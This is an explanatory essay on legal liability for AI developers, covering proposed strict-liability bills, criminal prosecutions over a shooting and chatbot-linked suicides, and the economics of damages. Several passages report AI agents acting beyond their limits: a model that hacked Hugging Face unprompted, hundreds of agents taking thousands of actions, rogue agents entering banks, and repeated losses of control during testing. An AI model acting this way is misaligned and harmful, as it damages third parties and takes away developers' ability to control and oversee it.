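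The ARCH Act reverses Andreessen Horowitz's presumption. If a terrorist used a model to help make a bioweapon, the Act would hold the frontier developer liable. Users and ordinary deployers would be exempt from the Act, though not from other laws. Developers of open-weight models would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) supports dropping the fault requirement mainly because frontier AI remains highly risky even with safeguards, and because victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the labs.

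Despite its name, the ARCH Act would probably reach some everyday harms, because it adds up all the deaths and injuries that a developer's models cause over any twelve months, even if they come from separate events. If a popular chatbot caused 100 separate deaths in a year through bad medical advice, every family could sue without proving negligence or a defect, but none could use the Act if there were only 99. A family could not know whether the Act applied without counting the deaths of strangers, each with its own dispute about causation. Legislators who want strict liability only for disasters should require a single event, as SB 53 does in its definition of catastrophic risk.

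Members of Congress have begun to propose special protection for people who never chose to use an AI product. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Such actions are close to what happened to Hugging Face and to the harm that Weil's Rhode Island bill addresses. The effect will depend on the final wording, especially on whether a careful developer would have a defence.

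Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the act as a minimum standard that would leave states free to adopt stronger protections. Beyer was still asking for comments on the text.

| Rule | When the developer pays | Position in early December 2026 |
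|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | For critical harms, only if reckless or intentional, once it publishes safety documents | Went to a committee in February 2026; no sign of passage |
| Ball's certification plan | Not for customers' misuse, if certified | Proposal |
| RISE Act | Not if it makes the required disclosures | Not law |
| SB 1047 | If it failed to take reasonable care against critical harms | Vetoed in 2024 |
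| AI LEAD Act | If it was careless or a safer design was available | Not law |
| EU directive | If a defect caused the injury, even without carelessness | Covers products marketed after 9 December |
| Future of Life Institute's product bill | If the model was defective | Model bill for states |
| SAFE AI Act | For unintended actions against third parties | Outline and draft |
| ARCH Act | For any catastrophic harm, regardless of fault | Model bill for states |

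American lawmakers have passed much narrower rules so far. Ramakrishnan lists two California laws from 2025. AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that nobody is liable because the AI acted autonomously. It would prevent OpenAI from blaming its model for a hack, but a plaintiff would still have to prove negligence or some other claim. SB 243 lets people sue the operators of companion chatbots over certain injuries.

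The AI LEAD Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. By then the European rules will have applied for less than a month, and a case under them will probably take several years to reach a higher court.

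## Criminal liability for AI companies and their staff

The rules covered so far mostly determine who pays for a harm. Prosecutors can also seek prison sentences for executives, a penalty the company cannot take on for them. In 2026 the attorneys general of Florida and Arizona opened criminal investigations of AI developers, but neither had announced charges by early December.

Prosecutors generally must prove a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, and attribute both to the company or person they charge. Suppose a manager approves a chatbot that later explains a suicide method to a teenager. The manager acts with intent if he wants a user to die, and with knowledge if he is practically certain that his decision will cause a death. He is reckless if he is aware of a serious and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway. He is criminally negligent if he misses a risk that any reasonable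 person would have seen and the failure is gross, meaning worse than the ordinary negligence a plaintiff must prove in a civil negligence suit.

### The Florida shooting

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026, after prosecutors had read the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) cites state law, under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Uthmeier says the chatbot advised the man on guns and ammunition, and that a person who had done the same would face murder charges.

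The case for prosecuting OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting is weakest on intent. ChatGPT is neither a person nor an employee, so it has no state of mind that a court could attribute to OpenAI. In Florida, someone who helps with a crime is guilty of it only if they intend it to happen. Prosecutors would therefore need to show that someone at OpenAI intended the shooting, and nothing public suggests that anyone did. The chat records described in WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting* include questions, asked hours before the attack, about when the student union was busiest and how many victims it takes to draw media attention. OpenAI says it identified the account after learning of the shooting and then told the police. If that is true, probably no employee knew of the plan in time to stop it.

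The US Supreme Court was similarly strict in a 2023 civil case, holding that Twitter, Google and Facebook had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by letting the group's supporters use their services as everyone else did. Florida's lawyers could reply that ChatGPT answered this man's specific questions, which is closer to helping him than hosting a post would be. That would strengthen their case on the act of aiding, but not on intent.

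Manslaughter seems a more realistic charge, because in Florida "culpable negligence" is enough, although the state's courts treat that as close to recklessness. The subpoenas would suit that charge. Prosecutors asked for OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes, with the date of every change since March 2024. They also asked for charts of its executives and managers on three dates. These documents might show that somebody knew ChatGPT was missing warning signs and had the authority to fix it.

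Causation would then become the main obstacle, because the prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the gunman's own decision to kill did not break the causal chain between OpenAI's carelessness and the deaths. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Uthmeier has called the question "uncharted territory" but noted that corporations have been convicted of crimes before. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026), a late September report on his civil case, described the criminal side only as a probe into possible charges.

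### Suicides

Some states have a crime that appears to fit the suicide cases better. In California, it is a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent, however, and OpenAI's staff did not want Adam Raine or Mathias Habib to die.

Involuntary manslaughter does not require that intent, and words alone can be enough to commit it. In 2014 a Massachusetts teenager, Michelle Carter, told her boyfriend by phone to get back into a truck that was filling with carbon monoxide. A judge convicted her in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld the verdict. But Carter knew whom she was talking to and what he was doing at that moment, whereas an AI developer, like a phone company, knows only that some of its users are in danger. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would probably need to show a more specific failure, such as a manager releasing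 a model after reading test results that showed its safeguards failed in long conversations.

Indiana's prosecution of Ford is the nearest precedent for charging a company with homicide over a product's design. Three teenagers died there in 1978 when their Ford Pinto caught fire after a collision, and the state charged Ford with reckless homicide over the position of the fuel tank. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980. A conviction would have carried a maximum fine of $30,000.

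Free speech protections could narrow the charges further. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but kept the ban on assisting it, which can include telling someone how to do it. If other courts made the same distinction and treated a chatbot's replies as speech, a developer would be more exposed to prosecution for instructions on methods than for flattery or bleak philosophy. The Habibs' account, in which ChatGPT talked their son into nihilism, would then be a poor basis for a prosecution.

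### Hacking by AI agents

When OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no outsider had asked it to, so there was no criminal user to blame. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, targets people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and no one has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit against OpenAI that may bring out evidence of a less culpable state of mind. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. If Bonta proves this, it would support a finding of recklessness, though not intent.

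Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that about 700 agents took some 17,600 actions over two and a half days. OpenAI also allegedly admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, although it had publicly reported only 27 incidents. A jury would want to know how many of those losses of control came before July, because a company that has already lost control dozens of times can hardly call the next time unforeseeable.

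Arizona's criminal investigation also concerns agents. On 18 November the state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her office was investigating OpenAI and other companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". According to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*, she declined to name the other companies or the banks and said her office was considering whether anyone was still breaking state law. Nobody has publicly explained what the agents did inside the banks or whether any customer lost money, so it is too early to judge the case.

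Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October to close the gap in the hacking law. It would make developers criminally liable if they failed to build reasonable safeguards when they "knew, or had reason to know" that an agent could hack. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly or face prison.

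Every leading developer knows that its models can hack, so that element would almost always be met. The trial would mostly be about whether the safeguards were reasonable, as in a negligence suit, but an executive could go to prison. The reported wording for developers is easier for a prosecutor to satisfy than the recklessness standard Hawley outlined in September.

### Attributing a crime to a company or its officers

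Since a company has no mind, courts attribute its employees' intent to it. In federal cases, a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the employee broke company policy. For serious crimes, some states also require that a senior manager took part in the conduct or recklessly tolerated it.

An AI developer's knowledge may be spread over several teams. One engineer may know that a safeguard fails and another may know the launch date, while neither knows both. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees of the Bank of New England knew. That approach would help a prosecutor prove an AI developer's knowledge. Courts are more reluctant to combine employees' states of mind to establish intent, so it would not supply the intent needed for a murder charge.

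Convicting an individual officer is usually harder, because the prosecutor must prove what that person did and knew. *United States v. Park* (1975) is the main exception. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, warned the company, and found them again months later. Park said he had left sanitation to subordinates he trusted.

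The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. It was enough that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had not done so. An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Park's fine was $250, but officers convicted under the rule can go to prison. Two executives of an Iowa egg company were each sentenced to three months in prison after its eggs caused a large salmonella outbreak in 2010.

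The *Park* rule depends on a statute. Congress had already made it a crime to store food in unsanitary conditions, without requiring proof of a guilty state of mind, and the Court decided which officers had committed it. The same law covers medical devices, including some diagnostic software, so the head of a company that sells a defective AI diagnostic tool may already be exposed to prosecution. No comparable federal statute makes it a crime to release an unsafe general-purpose model, and courts do not apply *Park* to murder or manslaughter.

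Congress could make it a misdemeanour to release a frontier model that had not passed certain safety tests. Sam Altman could then be in the same position as Park and could be convicted without having seen the test results. If he argued that he was powerless because nobody knows how to control such a model, a prosecutor would answer that he could have declined to release it.

### Khan and Sacks on existing law

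Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, wrote on X on 13 September 2026 that enforcers could already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous, unvetted or defective products, without new statutes. She added that some state attorneys general were exploring criminal liability for companies and executives whose models are involved in crimes, according to The Tribune's *Existing US laws can hold AI firms, CEOs liable for dangerous products*.

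David Sacks said the next day that he shared Khan's view. 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg, summarises Khan's post as a warning that companies releasing unsafe technology could face civil or even criminal cases. Sacks's quoted remarks are about companies' basic duty to make their own products safe. He and Khan therefore agree that developers are responsible, but this doesn't show that he would welcome a prosecutor at Anthropic. Democratic Representative Ro Khanna was more direct, saying that people whose AI does illegal things should face "liability or criminal sanctions", according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*.

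Most of Khan's examples concern civil law, though. The ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which she applies to companies that ship agents without adequate safeguards, mainly leads to civil orders and penalties. Her precedent for personal liability, the FTC's action against chief executives over poor data security, was also civil. In WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), the transcript of an NPR interview, she mentions hacking laws and says that some existing laws carry criminal liability. They do, but the federal hacking law requires intent, which is a serious obstacle in the cases she has in mind. She is more careful in *Slippery slop*, where she describes criminal law as a remedy for "more egregious" corporate lawbreaking.

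Official warnings about criminal liability may not lead to prosecution. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other companies about chatbots that had flirted with children, saying the conduct appeared to violate their states' criminal laws, according to WTOP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). No prosecution is known to have followed. Two months later, Senator Josh Hawley and several colleagues introduced the GUARD Act, which would create new crimes for companies whose AI solicits minors for sexual content or produces it for them, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025).

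### Criminal statutes in civil suits

Private plaintiffs can use criminal law in a civil case, although they cannot prosecute anyone. The three suits that Tech Justice Law announced in October 2026 allege manslaughter and deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide, according to IT-Online.

A plaintiff in a civil suit can use a crime as evidence of negligence. In California, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the statute exists to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. The law against encouraging suicide exists to protect people like Mathias Habib, though OpenAI could try to rebut the presumption by showing that it acted reasonably. Legislatures also let victims of some crimes sue, as Congress did in the federal hacking law, so Hugging Face might have such a claim.

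The family needs no conviction and only has to meet the civil standard of proof. It still has to prove the state of mind the statute requires, and a chatbot's encouragement may not count as deliberate conduct by OpenAI. Manslaughter is easier to establish because criminal negligence is enough, but it is harder to prove than the ordinary negligence claim in the same complaint, so a family that can prove it hardly needs it to establish fault. Proving manslaughter may be more useful for punitive damages, for which California requires "clear and convincing" evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

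If OpenAI lost such a suit, it would pay damages and nobody would have a criminal record. A conviction would matter much more to the families, because a company generally cannot dispute in a later civil case what a criminal jury has found against it.

### Whether prison would deter more than damages

Some supporters of prosecution expect prison to deter reckless development better than damages do. Suppose a company would gain $2 billion by releasing a model six months early, and its lawyers expect the early release to lead to $300 million in damages. The company will release it, insure part of the loss and charge customers for the rest. The chief executive keeps the bonus while shareholders bear most of the cost. A prison term would fall on the person who made the decision, who could not insure against it or pass it on to customers.

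Criminal and civil liability differ less than they seem to. Directors' insurance normally pays for defence lawyers until a court finds the director guilty, and some states, including California, also forbid insurance against punitive damages in civil cases. Deterrence also depends on the probability of conviction. A 1% chance of two years in prison is an expected sentence of about a week. Many executives would change their plans to avoid even that chance, but someone who expects to become a billionaire, or thinks a rival would build something worse, might accept it.

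Like the threat of lawsuits, fear of prison can make executives avoid information. Under a recklessness standard, a manager who never read the safety report has a better defence than one who did. The rule in *Park* removes that advantage, which is probably the best reason to adopt a similar rule for AI.

Criminal convictions have had mixed effects on companies. The Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started a wildfire. It paid a fine of about $3.5 million, far less than the roughly $13.5 billion it agreed to pay the victims of several fires. No executive went to prison, and the company still supplies electricity. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after it was convicted in 2002 of obstructing justice, because a convicted firm could not audit public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three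 years later, but the firm did not recover.

An AI developer needs no comparable licence to train a model, so a conviction would not automatically shut it down, though it might lose government contracts and cautious customers. Its rivals could carry on, so to stop the whole industry prosecutors would need a law that made frontier development itself a crime. No American legislature has passed one.

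Many people would reserve prison for knowing or reckless conduct because it is frightening. A company that causes $10 million of harm can pay $10 million and keep selling a product that does more good than that, but an executive facing prison has no similar option. If an honest mistake could lead to prison, executives would withhold useful products, and experienced engineers might refuse to sign safety approvals. A ban on reckless releases demands much less, because executives can obey it by acting on warnings the company already has.

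This is persuasive for chatbots that answer medical questions but less reassuring for frontier research, whose leaders say publicly that their work could be catastrophic. Prosecutors could use such statements to show that an executive was aware of a risk, although a general warning about extinction does not prove that the executive was aware of the specific risk that led to a particular teenager's death.

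### The case against strict criminal liability

Strict criminal liability would allow a conviction without a guilty state of mind. Critics within the AI safety movement argue that it suits neither of the cases that worry them most. They say ordinary criminal law already covers a malicious person who uses a model to do serious harm. They consider it unreasonable to punish a developer regardless of fault if it honestly but wrongly believed its model was safe, because the mistake could belong to the computing provider, the developer, the deployer, the user or nobody. They also think legislators would never pass such a law.

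The first point is incomplete, because a prosecutor who convicts the malicious user may still want to charge a developer who knowingly ignored the danger. That charge would be based on recklessness and would not require strict liability. The second point seems right for serious crimes, and *Park* is less of a counterexample than it appears, since it applies only to officers with the power to prevent the violation. The critics would prefer to make developers prove that they had taken care. That could work in civil suits, but in an American criminal trial the prosecution must prove every element of the crime.

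The political prediction may already be out of date. In September 2026 Uthmeier proposed a Florida law with criminal penalties for any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product that "participates" in a crime. The penalties include fines, outside monitors and suspension from the state, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. As described, the proposal does not mention fault, but Uthmeier had not released the text, the legal standard or a definition of participation, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies*. If the law does not require knowledge or recklessness, a company could be guilty because a burglar asked its chatbot for directions.

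Perry (2026) reports in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* that Uthmeier has acknowledged the state "can't lock up a company". The harshest penalty in the proposal, suspension, would remove a chatbot from the Florida market, but the developer could continue to train its successors in any other state.

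## When damages shrink or close an industry

Florida's proposed suspension penalty would take a chatbot off the market by order. Damages work less directly, because a developer that loses a lawsuit can pay the family and keep training its next model. Awards slow development only if they change what the company can afford or expects to earn, and companies can absorb the cost in several ways before that happens.

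### From a court award to less development

The simplest way damages shrink an industry is by raising prices. A company that expects injury claims to cost $2 per user a year will try to charge $2 more a year, and will lose only the customers who value the product at less than the new price.

A company can also withdraw the feature that attracts the lawsuits. Character ended open-ended chats for under-18s after a growing number of lawsuits from families, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Bayer, which owns the weedkiller Roundup, faced cancer lawsuits brought mostly by American gardeners. From 2023 it replaced the ingredient at issue in the products it sells to them, but kept selling the original to farmers. An AI developer could likewise exclude teenagers, or close its consumer app and sell only to businesses, while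 training larger models than before.

Frontier AI development depends on investors' money, so lawsuits affect it mainly by changing what investors expect, unless the damages are large enough to exhaust the company's funds. An award for a past injury does not make the next model less profitable. Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to train and should bring in $15 billion. A $3 billion bill for injuries caused by the previous model leaves the $5 billion profit unchanged, so a company that has the cash, or can raise it, goes ahead. If the company expects the new model itself to cause $6 billion in claims, the project would lose $1 billion, and the company has a reason to stop.

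Even when damages bankrupt a company, its product often stays on sale. Under US Chapter 11, a company keeps operating while a judge supervises its reorganisation or sale, and a buyer can usually take the assets without most of the old claims. A trained model is easy to move to a new owner's computers. Claims would shrink the whole industry only if they were large enough to deter the buyer and the company's rivals too.

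### A chatbot with a billion users

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and its developer loses 200 claims a year at $10 million each. It owes $2 billion a year, or $2 a user. If it loses 20,000 claims a year, it owes $200 billion, or $200 a user.

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $100 billion in annual revenue by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026). Suppose the chatbot's developer has half that revenue and 5% of its users pay for a subscription.

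| | 200 lost claims a year | 20,000 lost claims a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total damages | $2bn | $200bn |
| Cost per user | $2 | $200 |
| Cost per paying user | $40 | $4,000 |
| Share of $50bn revenue | 4% | 400% |

The developer could recover $2 billion by charging subscribers a little over $3 more a month. No plausible subscription price would recover $200 billion, which is twice the two companies' combined revenue.

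The smaller sum is close to what one frontier developer has already paid. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion over pirated books, the biggest copyright settlement in history according to *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The company had announced $13 billion of new investment a few days earlier, and it kept releasing models. But the settlement was a single payment, whereas the chatbot's developer would owe $2 billion every year. Music publishers and news organisations are now also pursuing Anthropic.

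Whether 20,000 claims is realistic depends mostly on causation. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year, so roughly 90,000 of a billion users would die this way even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The developer would have to be held responsible for about one in 450 of these deaths to lose 200 suicide claims, and for more than a fifth of them to lose 20,000. The higher figure seems very unlikely while families must prove that the person would otherwise have lived. Bad medical advice and agents that steal or destroy data could add many other claims, though.

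The $10 million average is also uncertain. Ordinary wrongful-death awards are often well below it. However, a Missouri jury awarded 22 women $550 million in compensation over talcum powder, an average of $25 million each, and added more than $4 billion in punitive damages. An appeals court later cut the total sharply.

### Wentworth's argument that liability is not a ban

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who has also proposed lawsuits as a deliberate strategy against AI companies, argues in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (Wentworth, 2023) that a product worth more than the harm it does can survive full liability. His example is a railway whose steam trains sometimes set fire to a farmer's crops. Banning the trains would stop the fires but also close the railway. If the railway is liable for the fires instead, it can pay for the damage and keep running,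 passing some of the cost on to passengers. It closes only if the fires destroy more than the trains are worth, in which case it should close.

Wentworth applies this to misuse too. When millions of people use a product, some will be careless or malicious, and he thinks only the manufacturer can reduce the total harm. He would therefore make carmakers pay for most crashes and AI companies pay for deepfakes and false reports. He expects this would make AI products somewhat more expensive and lead companies to do more to detect abusive users.

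Wentworth's main historical example is workers' compensation, which American states introduced in the early twentieth century. Employers had to pay a fixed sum for each injury regardless of fault, and workers gave up the right to sue for more. In Wentworth's account, companies kept hiring, put guards on their machines and had fewer accidents. The evidence is more mixed. The economist Price Fishback found that coal mine deaths rose after states adopted workers' compensation, possibly because miners worked out of their supervisors' sight and the promise of compensation made them less careful.

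Wentworth's argument depends on companies paying for the harm they cause and no more. He says punitive damages would be "basically equivalent to bans", since their purpose is to force a company to change. He allows a possible exception when many people are harmed but few sue. American law does not meet the condition that damages match the harm, so lawsuits could still shut down a worthwhile product even if Wentworth is right in theory.

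### Objections to Wentworth's argument

Readers of Wentworth's post objected, among other things, that sellers rarely collect the full value of what they sell, a point Ramakrishnan also makes against Weil. In the chatbot example, 20,000 claims cost $200 per user. If the average user would pay $500 a year to keep the chatbot, it does far more good than harm. But the developer earns only $50 per user and cannot easily charge people who are used to a free product.

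A defender of the post answered that prices would adjust, because every competitor would face the same liability. That works for cars, but an AI developer also competes with foreign companies that American courts may struggle to reach, and with open-weight models that people download for free. Someone in the same discussion suggested that open-source projects could protect their developers by setting up limited-liability companies. If so, heavy liability might move some users from chatbots whose owners can pay damages to ones whose owners can't.

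Malicious users are a bigger problem for the argument. If a car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a death valued at $10 million, it should cost $1,000 more, and the higher price reduces deaths because people buy fewer cars. But if airlines had to pay damages for terrorist attacks, higher fares would reduce the number of flights without reducing the number of terrorists. Raising a chatbot's price would similarly drive away thousands of harmless subscribers before it deterred a determined poisoner. Wentworth's revised proposal would let the manufacturer sue the culprit afterwards. One reader pointed out that a chainsaw maker could then recover far more from a murderer as rich as Bill Gates than from an ordinary one, so it would have a reason to charge billionaires less.

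The objection is weaker when an AI developer ignored an obvious warning, since a developer, unlike a chainsaw maker, can close accounts and improve its model's refusals.

Juries can also make mistakes, and they may award more against a rich defendant. In Wentworth's example, a customer scalded by McDonald's coffee won a large punitive award in 1994, although the judge reduced it. A reader replied that she had first asked for $20,000 and that McDonald's had offered $800. If most injured customers accept such offers or never complain, the company underpays, like the one whose shopping agent overcharged people by $10. Across an industry, overpaying in one famous case could roughly offset underpaying in hundreds of obscure ones, but no company can rely on that.

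The cost of defending lawsuits can drive a product off the market even if the company wins. Merrell Dow withdrew the morning-sickness drug Bendectin in 1983 after parents blamed it for birth defects, although the company won most of the cases that went to trial. Later research cleared the drug, and the same combination of ingredients returned to American pharmacies thirty years later.

Another objection is that a single event can cause enough losses to bankrupt a company whose products do more good than harm over the long run. Readers argued about whether liability for the attacks of 11 September 2001 would have bankrupted Boeing, which made the planes. One estimate was roughly $500 million, based on a typical life insurance payout for each of the 3,000 victims. Another, at $12.5 million a life, was $37.5 billion before counting injuries or buildings, an amount comparable to Boeing's entire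 value at the time. Manufacturers that expected such liability would have raised prices and bought insurance beforehand, but insurers do not always offer enough coverage.

The objection most useful for thinking about chatbots concerns hospitals. Wentworth suggested that, in the purest form of his rule, a hospital would pay for any death in its care. If a crash victim would certainly die without treatment but has an 80% chance of survival with it, the hospital would face an expected bill of $2.5 million for admitting her, at $12.5 million per death. Another reader answered that the hospital should pay only for making her chances worse.

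Whether liability acts as a price or a ban for the chatbot above depends on the same distinction. If its developer had to pay for all 90,000 suicides among its users, it would owe $900 billion a year, even if the chatbot had prevented more deaths than it caused. If it pays only for deaths that would not otherwise have happened, the bill may be a small share of revenue. Wentworth's claim is therefore persuasive for products whose sellers collect much of the benefit and whose harms courts can measure. General-purpose chatbots meet both conditions poorly, so full liability might shrink the industry by more than the harm justifies.

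### Where liability removed products

American light aircraft manufacturing is the standard example of an industry that lawsuits nearly destroyed. US factories' shipments of small aircraft fell from 17,811 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. The manufacturers' yearly liability costs rose from about $24 million to more than $200 million between the late 1970s and the mid-1980s. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, and Piper went bankrupt in 1991. A light aircraft can fly for forty years, so the companies faced claims over planes they had sold decades before.

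In 1994 Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over small planes and parts more than 18 years old. Cessna built a new factory and resumed production, and shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000. The recovery supports the view that liability had held the industry back, but shipments were still less than a sixth of their 1978 level. Most of the decline had also happened by 1983, when shipments were down to about 2,700 after a recession, high interest rates and a rise in fuel prices, and buyers could choose from a large stock of used planes.

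The 1994 law also let economists test whether the lawsuits had made flying safer. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) compared planes before and after their eighteenth birthday, when the manufacturer's liability ended, and found that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%. Owners appear to have become more careful once they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer, for example by flying less at night and retiring older planes. The result applies to products whose users control much of the risk, which is partly true of a chatbot but hardly true of an agent that hacks a stranger.

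Vaccines provide stronger evidence that liability can remove a good product. In the early 1980s, parents blamed the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough for brain damage in their children. Lawsuits over it rose from one in 1978 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. The price of a dose rose from well under a dollar to $11.40 in 1986, of which about $8 was for legal claims. Manufacturers left the market, and for a time only one company supplied the country. Officials asked doctors to postpone some booster doses because of the shortage. Later research did not support the claim that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage.

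Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault scheme. Families claim first from a fund financed by a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, without having to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The scheme has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988, and supplies recovered. Amy Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) studied three policies that made vaccines more profitable, including this one, and found a 2.5-fold increase in new clinical trials for the affected diseases. That figure covers all three policies, so it does not isolate the effect of limiting lawsuits.

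A vaccine maker collects only a small part of the benefit of each dose, because immunising one child also protects others. Developers of free chatbots have a similar problem, but they are much richer than the vaccine divisions were, and no government has decided that every child needs a chatbot.

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo's *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) provides the best evidence on how liability affects research. In the late 1980s a company called Vitek sold jaw implants coated with Teflon, and many of them failed. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defence. DuPont and other large chemical companies then stopped selling materials for permanent implants, which had brought them very little money.

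Galasso and Luo compared implant patents with patents for other medical devices, which did not depend on those materials, before and after the suppliers withdrew. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. The suppliers' own patenting of new plastics did not fall noticeably. This comparison is more convincing than the aircraft figures because it has a control group, although patents are an imperfect measure of useful products.

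The AI companies most like DuPont are those that supply a general model or cloud computing to a small firm with a risky product. If a medical start-up goes bankrupt and its patients can sue the model's developer, the developer may stop serving medical start-ups. Galasso and Luo's results suggest that such a withdrawal would harm products built on frontier models more than the models themselves.

### Where liability encouraged research or safety

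In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared the cost of liability insurance in each industry with research spending by large American manufacturing businesses in the early 1980s. At low to moderate levels, higher liability costs were associated with more research spending and more new products. At the average level in their sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. At very high levels, liability discouraged innovation.

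A plausible explanation is that companies facing moderate liability invest in safer designs, while those facing extreme liability abandon the product. The study shows a correlation across industries, so some other feature of the high-spending industries could account for part of it. But the correlation is hard to reconcile with the idea that any increase in liability slows innovation. An AI developer with $2 billion in liability costs and $50 billion in revenue might put more money into research on safer models.

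Anaesthesia probably became safer under the threat of lawsuits. American anaesthetists paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in medicine in the early 1980s. Their professional society began studying insurers' closed claims in 1985 and found that many of the deaths involved breathing problems that nobody had noticed in time. It adopted standards for monitoring patients in 1986. The US Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (1999) estimated that deaths fell from two per 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 or 300,000. Critics dispute the size of the fall, and better drugs and equipment contributed to it. The lawsuits produced evidence about what went wrong, which secret chatbot settlements do not.

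### Where companies paid and survived

Cigarette makers won or outlasted nearly every private lawsuit for four decades. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years, and on the same day the two biggest raised their prices by 45 cents a pack. The payments depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell, so they work like a tax that smokers pay. Americans now buy less than half as many cigarettes as they did in 1998, but taxes and public smoking bans also contributed. The leading brands are still on sale. The main lesson for AI is that companies can survive a bill larger than their annual revenue if they can spread it over decades and pass it on to customers.

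Opioid makers did worse, though their drugs remain available. Purdue Pharma, which makes OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in 2019. In November 2025 a judge approved a $7.4 billion plan under which the Sackler family gives up ownership and a new company with a public purpose takes over the business. Two other manufacturers, Endo and Mallinckrodt, went through bankruptcy and kept producing. Johnson & Johnson, a much larger company for which opioids were a minor product, stopped selling them in the United States in 2020 and agreed to pay up to $5 billion.

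Among drug companies, the one with the most other business to lose left the opioid market, while the ones that depended on opioids continued under new owners. By the same logic, Google might give up companion chatbots before a start-up that sells nothing else would. But frontier models are central to what the leading AI companies do, so it would take much larger claims to make them stop.

### Ball's account of American tort law

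Dean Ball, who has proposed the certification scheme for AI developers, thinks American tort law has done far wider damage than these cases suggest. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (Ball, 2025) describes how judges and scholars expanded product liability in the mid-twentieth century, expecting companies to compete on safety and insurers to spread the cost. Ball argues that companies instead became cautious and insurers retreated. Malpractice premiums rose by 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, some nurseries could barely afford insurance, and towns removed diving boards from their swimming pools. In his view, injured people also gained little, since a few won huge awards and most got nothing.

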